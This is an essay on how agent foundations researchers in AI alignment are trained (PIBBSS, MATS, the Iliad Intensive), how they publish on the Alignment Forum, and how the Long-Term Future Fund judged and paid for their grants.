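PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) began in 2021. Nora Ammann co-founded it and led it until June 2024. It recruits researchers from other disciplines and matches them with mentors for a summer. Applicants submit a CV and a letter, then a research proposal as a trial. Those who get through are interviewed, and the mentors make the final decisions.

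In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a donor who worked at MATS explains his $25,000 gift. He valued PIBBSS as a place for basic research that might not pay off and that few other institutions would support. He also wanted the field to have more "connectors", people who can link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months of training. At the time, MATS gave its scholars ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose them to suit the mentors' existing projects.

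He named three successes. Adam Shai brought computational mechanics, a theory of the internal states that an ideal predictor needs, to the study of neural networks. Martín Soto worked on "logical updatelessness", a problem in decision theory. Gabriel Weil worked on using tort law to make AI companies liable for harm. Only Soto's project clearly belongs to agent foundations in the older, MIRI sense.

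The gift is weak evidence of quality. The donor wrote that he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts, such as those at PIBBSS, but he had not examined how PIBBSS selected its fellows. Ammann replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research output of the first two years. She had seen intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because the researchers had no way to test them, so she wanted 10 to 15 per cent of each cohort to do empirical machine learning.

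The donor worried about a drift towards mainstream work. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like them. Lucas Teixeira, its research director, said it would. He also thought Carnot and Shannon had benefited from the practical engineering of their time.

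The discussion turned to whether anyone should spend years training theorists if powerful AI may arrive soon. The donor thought agent foundations would be especially useful in two cases. AI progress might stall, or governments might halt it and have AI systems work on alignment, in which case human experts would have to check the results. A commenter thought the second argument was the best one available, but wanted to postpone work that would be slow to produce results until it was clear there would be time. Training is harder to postpone than research, because a theorist who needs two years of training won't be ready when a halt begins unless the training started earlier.

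MATS is much larger. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. By its ninth programme, MATS offered 12 weeks of mentored research, with funding, housing and offices in Berkeley and London. It reported that more than 450 researchers had taken part over three and a half years, and that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The same analysis cautions that engaged and successful alumni tend to be the ones who answer MATS's surveys.

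A minority of places at MATS go to theory. The PIBBSS donor estimated that about half of the technical research there was basic, but this included interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and tests of AI models as well as agent foundations. One alumnus quoted in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* was doing "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Jesse Hoogland, who took part in the third programme, calls MATS the turning point that made him a safety researcher. He now directs Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

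### Wentworth's postmortem

In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 40 per cent of respondents had no degree above a bachelor's and only 20 per cent had a doctorate. John Wentworth, who had mentored in MATS, argued in his postmortem *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) that the field was recruiting people with too little technical knowledge. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

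He offered two explanations. The first is selection. Alice and Bob are new to the field, and each has a few months to work on a problem. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people would use to check. She comes to understand why this is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on, and funders continue to pay him because they can see those results, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes anyone safer. After some years, most of the people in the field are like Bob.

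The second explanation is that newcomers flinch when they reach the core of a hard problem. They see no way to begin, turn within seconds to something easier, and justify the switch afterwards.

Wentworth had noticed that physicists often saw how to approach the problem, and he thought the work required roughly the skill of a "physics postdoc". He had tried training people who lacked it, and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He didn't think the qualification itself mattered, since he has only an undergraduate degree. In the comments he explained that he had in mind how much applied mathematics physicists know, more than their raw intelligence. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they have studied and borrowing the tools. He blamed the shortage of such people on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism,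 a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.

The discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* corrected this last point. Only about 20 per cent of the scholars in the last four or so MATS programmes had been undergraduates, and student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X and other sources. About half of those accepted were working professionals. These figures weaken Wentworth's account of where people come from, but they don't show that those people know enough mathematics.

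Another commenter thought he had the wrong skill in mind, and argued that new fields need people who can invent concepts and tolerate being confused for a long time, as Einstein did for about ten years before he arrived at special relativity. A sceptic replied that they had yet to see promising work from anyone with these qualities who wasn't also visibly very clever. Someone else pointed out that funders can't tell a patient thinker from an unproductive one if neither produces results for years.

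Wentworth had little evidence for his own standard. He relied on his impressions of physicists and of the attendees at ILIAD, a theory conference first held that year, who he thought were unlikely to flinch. One reader asked whether he had checked that physics postdocs make progress on the core problems, or whether they "just stare at the sheer cliff for longer". The ILIAD attendees were also a selected group, since they had chosen to attend a theory conference.

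One critic also noted that theorists' lists of the hard problems differ, so most of the lists must be wrong, and thought that researchers had wasted as much effort by persisting with doomed approaches as by choosing easy ones. Another took the opposite view to Wentworth's and called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". This critic thought that alignment became a serious subject only when people began to experiment on real models, and that theorists had gone wrong by assuming unlimited computing power and a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. A defender replied that mathematicians in every field study what happens in the limit, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones who had tried to do without the boundary.

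A doctoral student in physics then asked what someone like them should do. The student had no project ideas yet but was willing to work as an underpaid assistant while learning. One person suggested PIBBSS and others MATS. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had gone from workshop guest to MIRI employee, opposed MATS. He thought it would use up the student's energy and surround them with people who expected them to work on easy problems. He would rather have given them $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. A defender of MATS considered good mentors and critical peers too valuable to miss, but agreed that scholars had to write competitive grant applications too soon, and thought one or two years of unconditional funding would be better for some of them.

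The student had fewer options than they would have had earlier. A commenter who had written a replacement course said that BlueDot, whose introductory courses were usually recommended to beginners, had dropped its module on agent foundations.

### The Iliad Intensive

Iliad, the organisation that ran the conference Wentworth admired, began offering its own course in April 2026. One of its organisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had answered the postmortem with a parody about a researcher called John who dismisses work he hasn't followed. But the course recruits the kind of people Wentworth wanted, with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

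The Iliad Intensive normally lasts four weeks. Students attend from ten to six, five days a week, which Iliad counts as about six and a half hours of learning a day. They receive $5,000 towards travel and housing. Each of the 20 days of the April course had its own topic, and the topics fell into five groups: alignment in general, the theory of machine learning, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. The days mix lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises. On the reinforcement learning day, for example, students could either write programs that learn to move around a small grid or prove that the standard learning methods converge on the right answer.

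*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026), published in May, contains lecture notes and exercises from about 20 contributors, with solutions to the mathematical problems. One day deals with ideal agents, and its exercises lead students through proofs about AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, including a proof that an agent of this kind comes to predict its true environment correctly along the path it actually takes. The agent foundations day covers most of MIRI's 2014 agenda, including Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle, Vingean reflection, logical uncertainty, and updateless decision theory.

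Readers soon disputed part of that day's material. The notes present an argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds B, it will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then has B again and is three pennies poorer. The notes concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if its preferences were consistent and could be represented by a utility function, which gives every outcome a single numerical score.

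A reader objected that this conclusion is too strong. The example rules out circular preferences, but an agent may also have gaps in its preferences, where it neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. It can still avoid losses if it refuses any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. No utility function describes such an agent, because a utility function would rank every pair. A second reader agreed, but thought that most real tasks do rank all outcomes, as when a company wants more profit. Iliad also admitted that, although participants liked the course overall, the teaching was uneven and some doubted the choice of topics.

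Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for its April course. The admission standard was well below the level of a physics postdoc. One person who asked about applying had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had studied linear algebra and real analysis independently. Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for April, though the standard might rise.

The Iliad Intensive and the Iliad Fellowship grew out of a residency that Iliad organised with PIBBSS. PIBBSS advertised the residency as six weeks of full-time research, after which participants would look for philanthropic funding to continue or start new groups. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, the first notice of the two programmes, fellows work with a mentor for three months, and students who excel in the Intensive may go on to a fellowship. Iliad later added more of both, giving the dates from August onwards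 in its *Announcing* (2026). Iliad (2026) then added three further groups of fellows, arguing that little time remains before powerful AI arrives.

| Programme | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| April Intensive | 4 weeks from April 2026 | London |
| June Intensive | 6 June to 3 July | London |
| August Intensive | 10 to 28 August | Berkeley |
| September Intensive | 7 September to 2 October | London |
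| October Intensive | 5 to 30 October | Berkeley |
| November Intensive | 2 to 27 November | London |
| Summer Fellowship | June to August | London |
| Fall Fellowship | 7 September to 4 December | London |
| October Fellowship | 11 weeks from October | San Francisco Bay Area or London |
| November Fellowship | 2 November to 5 February 2027 | San Francisco Bay Area or London |
| December Fellowship | 1 December to 5 March 2027 | San Francisco Bay Area or London |

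### Compared with a doctorate

The Intensive provides about 130 hours of learning. A MIRIx group that met for four hours every other week would have needed 15 months to match that. The six-week trial of an online course in learning theory, described in its *Announcement*, required about four hours a week, or 24 in all. A doctoral student who studies 35 hours a week, 45 weeks a year, for four years works 6,300 hours. The Intensive amounts to about 2 per cent of this, and adding a 13-week fellowship at 35 hours a week would bring the total to about 9 per cent.

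The gap matters less if students have already had a long technical education. Iliad looks for fellows who may well have, or be working on, a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, though it doesn't require one. PIBBSS also recruits experienced academics. These programmes mostly help trained people change subject, and rely on universities to provide the years of technical study that Wentworth considered essential. MIRIx groups were open to people without that background but offered little to make up for it.

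Supervision is also much shorter than in a doctorate, where a supervisor follows one student for years and sees the false starts. A MATS or Iliad mentor has about three months, which favours problems the mentor already knows how to divide into small pieces. Students on the Intensive meet many specialists but typically study each topic for a day.

None of these routes ends with an externally examined thesis. Students on the Intensive can check their exercises against the solutions, and a mentor or selection committee may later decide whether they continue. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a shared graduate course at Fields Academy in Toronto for 2026–27, comes closer to formal assessment because students receive a grade for a final project. The course includes a week on agency and decision theory, and its reading list includes the Iliad curriculum.

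## The Alignment Forum as a place to publish and discuss

People who had finished a course or fellowship still needed a place to publish. From 2015, agent foundations researchers posted much of their work on web forums built for the purpose.

### The forum of 2015

Before the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened to the public in March 2015, some researchers discussed decision theory on a closed email list and others wrote posts for LessWrong. Newcomers couldn't find the email list or join it directly, and academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. MIRI helped to build the new forum because neither the list nor LessWrong suited it.

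LaVictoire (2015), in *Welcome, new contributors!*, described the forum's scope as decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and three other topics from MIRI's agenda: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, how to build an AI system that will let its developers correct it (corrigibility), and how a system could find out what people value (value learning). Moderators might close discussions of machine learning in general, effective altruism, human rationality or "non-technical philosophizing".

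The early authors came from MIRI's workshops. Of the eight articles MIRI listed at the launch, Fallenstein wrote three, and Slepnev, Christiano, Soares, LaVictoire and Benson-Tilsen wrote one each. Outsiders could sign up with a Facebook account and post a link to something they had written elsewhere. At first only members could see the link. Once one member liked it, other members could reply, and after two likes everyone could see it.

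The forum lasted about three and a half years. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold (2018) explained that the site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to get started on. He added that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment, and that researchers with different approaches needed to talk to each other. The move to the Alignment Forum gave theorists a wider readership, but they lost the only site devoted to their subject.

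According to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, a test version of the replacement appeared on 10 July 2018 and the finished site opened on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that the LessWrong team had worked with MIRI to import everything from the old forum and redirect its URLs, so old links would still work.

### Members, outsiders and karma

The LessWrong team runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum from a single database. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. The Alignment Forum shows only what its members write and what they or the administrators have selected from LessWrong.

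The team's guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), puts membership at about 50 to 100, the same as at the launch. Members came from organisations such as MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, or worked with people there. They can post and comment without review, and can promote any post or comment from LessWrong to the forum. A job in alignment does not by itself qualify someone for membership, because the team usually waits until several existing members are excited about the person's work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 300 full-time researchers in 2022, so most people in the field were probably not members.

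Readers' votes give each post and each author a score called karma. On LessWrong a post has two scores, one that combines everyone's votes and one that counts only the votes of Alignment Forum members and others with voting rights there. The Alignment Forum shows only the second. A theorist can see whether specialists valued a post or only general readers enjoyed it. One LessWrong user hated the resulting "status stratification", since only people whom moderators approved got the special votes. Another hoped that all readers could one day choose whose votes to count.

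Admission was informal in practice. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator recalls going through old applications shortly before an event and approving three or four people. The administrator expected new members to be people whose comments had earned promotion, people already known for good alignment work, or guests at a suitable event.

The forum's membership process frustrated a doctoral student working on interpretability, who described the experience in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). The student had applied three times without an answer, and heard from the moderators only because a co-author knew one of them. When the two published a long review of interpretability research on the forum, the student could not reply to comments on it. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference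 than to join the forum, and did not want academic colleagues to see the review only on a site about rationality.

A moderator apologised, blamed a software fault for blocking the replies, and said that the application form was never meant to get an answer, only to gather names for occasional rounds of invitations. The moderator also disagreed with the student's comparison, arguing that members are more like a journal's editors or referees than its authors because they decide what others will see. Most people with posts on the forum were not members. The moderators had considered inviting the student and decided against it, though they admitted they might have a blind spot about interpretability.

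The moderator had a fair point about membership, but the student also complained that an outsider could only post on LessWrong and hope the post would reach the Alignment Forum. Authors couldn't ask for a decision or learn why a post had failed. The moderator argued against a submission queue because it would take a lot of work and leave authors waiting for days without a response. The team introduced one anyway a few months later, in August 2021. To avoid leaving authors without a response, it published each submission on LessWrong immediately.

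### One post from draft to promotion

Suppose that Ana, a programmer whom nobody in the field knows, has found a new variant of the five-and-ten problem. Under the rules of August 2021, her post would go through these stages:

1. Ana logs in to the Alignment Forum with her LessWrong account, writes the post and submits it. She doesn't need an invitation, a degree or an employer.
2. The post appears on LessWrong immediately and joins the forum's review queue. Anyone can now read it, vote on it and comment.
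3. A forum member sees it on LessWrong and points out that her third step assumes what she wants to prove. Ana corrects the step the same evening. Two other members begin to argue about whether the correction works.
4. The administrators must decide within three days. They can take the discussion into account, and several members arguing about a post is a good sign that it belongs on the forum. Any member could also promote it without waiting for them.
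5. If they reject the post, Ana receives an explanation of at least one sentence, and the post stays on LessWrong. If they accept it, it appears on the forum too. She can then answer comments on it there and begin to collect forum karma.
6. Ana's next post has to go through review again. If members often promote her work and vote for it, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member.

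A journal would have been slower, but its referees would have had to read the whole paper. Since no forum member has to read Ana's paper, the administrators may have to judge a technical argument in three days with little help, and she may not learn from a one-sentence rejection whether the proof was wrong or the subject unsuitable. Promotion could be puzzling too. One non-member whose posts were promoted complained that the selection seemed haphazard and misrepresented his views on alignment. He asked for an explanation, more control, or the removal of all his posts from the forum.

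### The case against starting a journal

The founders wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that the internet had made a better method possible. Work posted on a forum appears at once, many readers can rate it, and anyone can link to it. The founders wanted researchers with very different approaches to work out common standards, and expected this to happen faster if they could argue in public every day. A single public site would also help newcomers, who could read the same discussions as the experts and begin contributing sooner.

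The forum also suited work that was not ready to be a paper. Its team told members they were welcome to share anything they would mention to a colleague or at a research workshop. Independent theorists had few other places for such conversations.

The founders restricted membership because almost all the researchers they consulted said they would not take part in an open forum. The researchers thought the discussion on most open forums was too poor. As a compromise, the founders connected the site to LessWrong, so that outsiders could contribute but specialists would see only a selection of what they wrote. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular users, and the connection also brought in readers, since many of the researchers the founders wanted were already checking LessWrong. In a survey of people invited to the test version, only one of 34 respondents expected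 to contribute less because of the connection.

The founders' case for the Forum is most convincing on speed and least convincing on how well posts are judged. Readers can vote in a second without giving reasons, and a high score may reflect how well a post is written or how famous its author is. *Review AI Alignment posts* reports that many people in the field later wanted more review, and *An alignment journal coming soon* revived the plan for a journal.

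### What members wanted to read

The same survey asked people how often they wanted to see each kind of post, assuming they saw one post a day. On a scale from 1 to 5, 1 meant once a year, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of everything they saw.

| Kind of post | Mean score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
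| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Explanations and summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Forecasts about advanced AI with no special bearing on alignment | 2.2 |

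Theory ranked first, but its lead over machine learning was small for a survey of 34 people, and the team had chosen whom to invite. The high score for informal discussion of methods is more striking, because journals publish little of it. Agent foundations researchers especially needed such discussion because they still disagreed about what would count as progress.

The 34 respondents also predicted how much they would write, and their answers added up to about one post and three comments a day. By August 2021 the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by several hundred researchers. That is an average of about two posts and nine comments a day since the launch, although the totals may include older material imported from elsewhere.

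Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 2,138 forum posts along with papers from arXiv, an online repository where scientists post papers without peer review. They sorted 3,201 articles from the two sources into five groups by content. The largest group, "alignment foundations", had 988 articles, or 31 per cent. This group is probably broader than agent foundations, so 31 per cent is not a direct measure of the field's share. Theorists tended to publish on the forum and researchers with more applied results on arXiv, and a few authors wrote much of the material.

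Nobody appears to have published a similar count for 2024 to 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers doubled to about 600 between 2022 and 2025. Interpretability and language model safety were among the field's largest areas in 2025, so theory's share of the forum has probably fallen. The forum may also have become quieter. In a September 2025 copy of its comment page, the newest comment was ten hours old and the next was two days old, but two comments are too few to establish a trend.

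### "Embedded Agency" as a publication

The Alignment Forum opened with the first part of "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant's account of agents that are part of the world they model. The LessWrong team commissioned this series and two other introductory ones for the launch, with a new post almost every day. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described "Embedded Agency" as an introduction to the institute's research.

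Demski and Garrabrant published a short version as a series of drawings and a longer one, *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, as ordinary text. In the longer version, they ask the reader to imagine building a robot that must learn for itself how to reach a goal in the real world. They then introduce Alexei, who plays a video game, and set out four things that nobody yet understands about how such a robot would work. The series mostly explains what confuses them and why they think several separate puzzles belong together, and it has no main theorem or experiment. A journal might have accepted this as a survey of open problems, but it would have been unlikely to publish a set of drawings.

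Demski and Garrabrant could also keep revising the series. They posted a lightly rewritten version on arXiv in February 2019, substantially updated every version in August 2020, and uploaded a further revision to arXiv that October. Readers could ask about unclear points in the comments. Under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, one reader asked what percentage of the alignment problem the series covered and what the rest was, and received a partial answer in the same thread.

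Many readers praised *Embedded Agents* in the comments. One wrote that it was the first time they felt they understood MIRI's research, and another wrote that nothing else they had read on alignment had addressed the right questions. A third, who could not follow MIRI's formal papers well enough to see the ideas behind them, was grateful for an account of the intuitions. These comments come mostly from people nominating the post for LessWrong's annual review, so they are not a fair sample.

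The series was less successful with beginners. The forum's guide put it first on the reading list for newcomers. One person who followed the list in late 2021 found the illustrated version a confusing way to start, but came to appreciate it later. Respondents to a small survey about how to enter the field did not rate it very useful either. It explains the problems clearly, but a newcomer may not see why anyone worried about AI should care whether an agent can prove things about itself.

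### An archive and a meeting place

Below *Embedded Agents*, the site lists about 70 later posts and comments that link to it, the last from February 2025. Some develop its ideas, such as the 2020 series "Cartesian Frames", which describes mathematically the different ways to divide a world into an agent and its environment. Others matter much less, such as a post about international relations. The list still lets a reader follow an idea through several years of argument without a citation index. Old discussions also stay open. One of the two comments from September 2025 was on an older comparison of decision theories, and anyone who had followed the original debate could reply.

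A post gets attention mainly when it is new, however, and how much it gets depends heavily on what else appears that day. On the day the test version opened in July 2018, the participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme all wrote up and posted their ideas. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts, so nobody had expected so many. Readers complained that they couldn't digest them all, and one said the posts would have received more discussion if they had been spread over several days. Participants also commented on each other's work less than the organisers had planned.

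The list of recent LessWrong posts shown with *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* (2025) gives a later example. A post on agent theory, "Unsupervised Agent Discovery", had 27 points and no comments after about five days. A $500 contest to imitate another user's writing style, posted the same day, had 29 points and 43 comments. A theorist could publish on LessWrong and learn nothing about whether the work was any good, while a journal author at least gets a decision and usually a referee's report. However, a single list is weak evidence, and LessWrong has a much broader readership than the Alignment Forum.

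The titles alone could put outsiders off. The theory posts that MIRI announced in October 2018 included "(A → B) → A" and "EDT Solves 5-and-10 With Conditional Oracles". EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, and 5-and-10 is the problem of the two banknotes. Regular readers would know both terms, but an academic decision theorist might know only the first and have to read back through years of posts to find the second.

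Academics also rarely cite forum posts. Authors can edit a post after publication, and a bibliography full of links to LessWrong may look odd to a referee. "Embedded Agency" avoided the problem of later edits because Demski and Garrabrant had a version on arXiv, which keeps every revision under a permanent number. Most authors would have to write a separate paper, and at first the forum's software made that harder. A mathematician who tested it in 2018 found that copied equations remained linked, so that editing one changed the other without warning. Authors could also no longer move whole articles to and from a text editor, as the old forum had allowed. The developers replied in the same discussion and soon added a plain-text editor that handled mathematics.

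The archive needs continuing upkeep too. In 2021 the team hoped the forum would become the field's library, but a reader of *Welcome & FAQ!* later pointed out that its reading list had nothing on interpretability and described only Christiano's early work. A team member agreed that it needed updating and offered to use a replacement paragraph if someone wrote one. The forum also depends on donations. In December 2025 its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, was asking for about $2 million to keep the forum, LessWrong and its other projects running for another year.

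## Grants to independent theorists

Independent theorists could publish on the Alignment Forum, but it didn't pay them. Those without an employer had to live on savings or apply for grants from funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which opened in 2017. A few managers used donations to fund projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, and in later years most of these projects concerned AI. By 2026, when its managers announced that it would close, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it.

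Research grants often served as independent theorists' salaries. Professors already have a salary, so they spend grant money on assistants, equipment or time away from teaching.

### From application to payment

Suppose that Ana, the programmer with a new variant of the five-and-ten problem, wanted six months to work on decision theory and applied to the LTFF in early 2023. Her application would have gone through these stages:

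1. Ana sends in a description of her project and a budget. She can do this at any time, whereas a few years earlier she would have had to wait for one of three rounds a year.
2. The fund turns down some applications at once because they are out of scope or clearly too weak. The chair passes Ana's to one manager, the principal investigator.
3. The investigator reads the application and some of Ana's earlier work, and may also interview her, contact her references or ask an outside expert.
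4. The investigator gives the application a score from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, but a manager with a close connection to Ana takes no part in the vote or the final discussion. Ana needs an average above the fund's current threshold.
5. The investigator compares Ana's budget with what she could earn elsewhere. The chair and the director of EA Funds then review the amount.
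6. EA Funds pays Ana, and the LTFF adds the grant to a public database. A manager may also publish an explanation, which Ana sees first. She can ask the fund to withhold her name, or to publish nothing about the grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* shows that whether an application was funded could depend on when it was submitted. The average score needed for funding was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 that August. An application that three fund managers scored 4, 2 and 2 would have averaged 2.67, which was enough in early 2023 but too low in August. The managers had raised the threshold because they had less money to give away. The whole field had also lost a source of support in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

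*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the LTFF made 327 grants and paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications and 50 per cent of those that passed the first screening, so it screened out about a quarter. Half of the applicants had an answer within 29 days.

Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, was less happy with how the fund worked. She thought that a "lively epistemic forum" had become a "solitary grantmaking machine". In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she explains that most managers gave it between three and ten hours a week alongside another job. Applications had risen from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. By then, most were read by only one manager, with Bergal as a second reader. Long waits for some applicants raised the average response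 time over the fund's whole history to 54 days.

The fund also explained its decisions less often. In 2020 and 2021 its managers wrote several paragraphs about most grants. Bergal stopped requiring this because the managers couldn't keep up with applications. The report on the 327 grants contains 15 longer explanations, and most of the other grants have a single line each in a table.

### What an average grant bought

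The 327 grants totalled $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. Large grants to organisations, such as $401,537 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $316,000 for MATS, raised the average above what many individuals received. The table shows how long $37,000 would have lasted at the rates six people working on theory received.

| Grantee | Work | Amount | Length | Per month | An average grant would last |
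|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Godoy | Study and research, probably in agent foundations, and a MIRIx group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | 6 months | $1,000 | 37 months |
| Alfred Harwood | Geometric rationality and its uses in decision theory and AI | $11,000 | 6 months | $1,833 | 20 months |
| Matthias Georg Mayer | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems | $24,000 | 6 months | $4,000 | 9 months |
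| Tamsin Leake | Formal alignment and agent foundations | $30,000 | 6 months | $5,000 | 7 months |
| Matt MacDermott | Agent foundations, continuing a MATS project | $24,000 | 3 months | $8,000 | 5 months |
| John Wentworth | Applications of natural abstraction | $180,000 | 12 months | $15,000 | 2½ months |

The rates differ so much partly because managers considered what each person could have earned in industry where they lived. Applicants also asked for different amounts, and some had a much longer record than others.

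Theory was a small part of what the LTFF paid for. Four of the 327 grants have "agent foundations" in their public descriptions, and together they come to about $74,000. Nine others funded closely related work, including Wentworth's and a doctorate on embedded agency, and bring the total to about $516,000, or 4 per cent of the money. The share depends on which projects one counts, and some grants have no public description.

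Theorists needed some evidence in their favour to get a grant, though they did not have to be famous. In August 2023 the fund invented a set of applications, modelled on real ones, to show donors what it would fund with different amounts of money. In one, a computer science graduate with a doctorate wanted $85,000 for a year to move into agent foundations. This applicant's earlier grant, to learn about machine learning safety, had led to nothing substantial. The managers would have funded the application only if they could return to their lower 2022 threshold. Another applicant had a doctorate in theoretical computer science and strong recommendations, lived in a cheap area, and wanted $55,000 to investigate how advanced AI models fail. The managers would have funded that person even with only $100,000 to spend in six months.

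### Judging work that few people could follow

Vanessa Kosoy's 2020 application was much harder to assess. She wanted to use learning theory, the study of how well a learner can do with limited data, to build a mathematical theory of advanced AI and its alignment. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), she received $100,000, more than a quarter of the money in that regular round.

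Oliver Habryka, who wrote the explanation, had not been able to understand Kosoy's research programme fully, so he relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought her approach to alignment was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising. Habryka could judge some of her other work directly. He had benefited from her research on quantilization, a way to limit how hard an AI system pursues its goal, and he thought highly of her criticisms of other people's research. He was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

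The fund gave Kosoy another $100,000 in April 2023 to cover half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had again received good references, but he had still spent little time on the central mathematics and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He guessed that the research would mostly help by exposing mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but said he was deferring to other people and did not much trust his own prediction.

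Researchers at MIRI, a small institute, had recommended Kosoy in 2020, and by 2023 MIRI was also sharing the cost of her stipend. Habryka listed "various public blog posts" as the result of her research, and he had not read the central work closely enough to judge its quality. A tenure committee, by contrast, usually reads outside letters alongside refereed papers, and a large discipline has many people who can write those letters.

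Bergal later named Kosoy among the grantees who stood out to her as great. Bergal had chaired the fund when it made the second grant, so her assessment is hardly independent. Other people also seem to have been learning from the research. In July 2022 the fund paid Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty that Kosoy helped to develop, before Malyasova joined MATS.

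A former LTFF manager was more worried about this way of working. In a comment on Bergal's reflections, they described a fund that moved money "primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. They wanted full-time staff, more training and a wider search for people to do the job. These changes would probably have made the fund faster and more consistent, but they would not by themselves have solved the problem with Kosoy's application, because a full-time manager would still have needed help from someone who understood the mathematics.

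#### A year for Adam Shimi

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a decision about a newcomer in unusual detail. Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in distributed computing (the study of how separate machines work together), asked for $60,000 to spend a year on alignment. He planned to explain existing research and look for a formal definition of goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

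Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, thought Shimi's review of earlier work on goal-directedness was an excellent introduction. He doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but he expected the attempt to reveal unstated assumptions, because researchers in AI safety often used vague language and misunderstood each other.

Gleave set a fairly high standard for long independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. He made an exception for Shimi because Shimi had learned to do research during his doctorate, was looking for a permanent job that the pandemic had made hard to find, and was getting about an hour of informal advice a week from Evan Hubinger of MIRI. Hubinger was also a guest manager at the LTFF that year, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

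Gleave was concerned that Shimi's publications had only six citations. He didn't know that part of computer science well enough to judge the papers, though one had appeared at what he understood to be a leading conference, so he relied mainly on Shimi's recent posts about AI. They were a brief record, but Gleave could at least judge them himself, which Habryka could not do with most of Kosoy's work.

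#### Paying for research that a manager doubts

John Wentworth received $35,000 in the same round to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that a few summary facts about a complicated thing contain nearly everything that matters from a distance, and that different minds will tend to learn the same ones. For example, a gas has too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not vote.

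Fund managers sometimes supported theorists whose approach they doubted. The LTFF made several grants to Alexander Turner, who tried to prove mathematically when AI systems would seek power over their environment. Habryka had never been excited about this direction, but he thought the grants were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it was especially important to reward someone whose results suggested that the funder's doubts were partly wrong.

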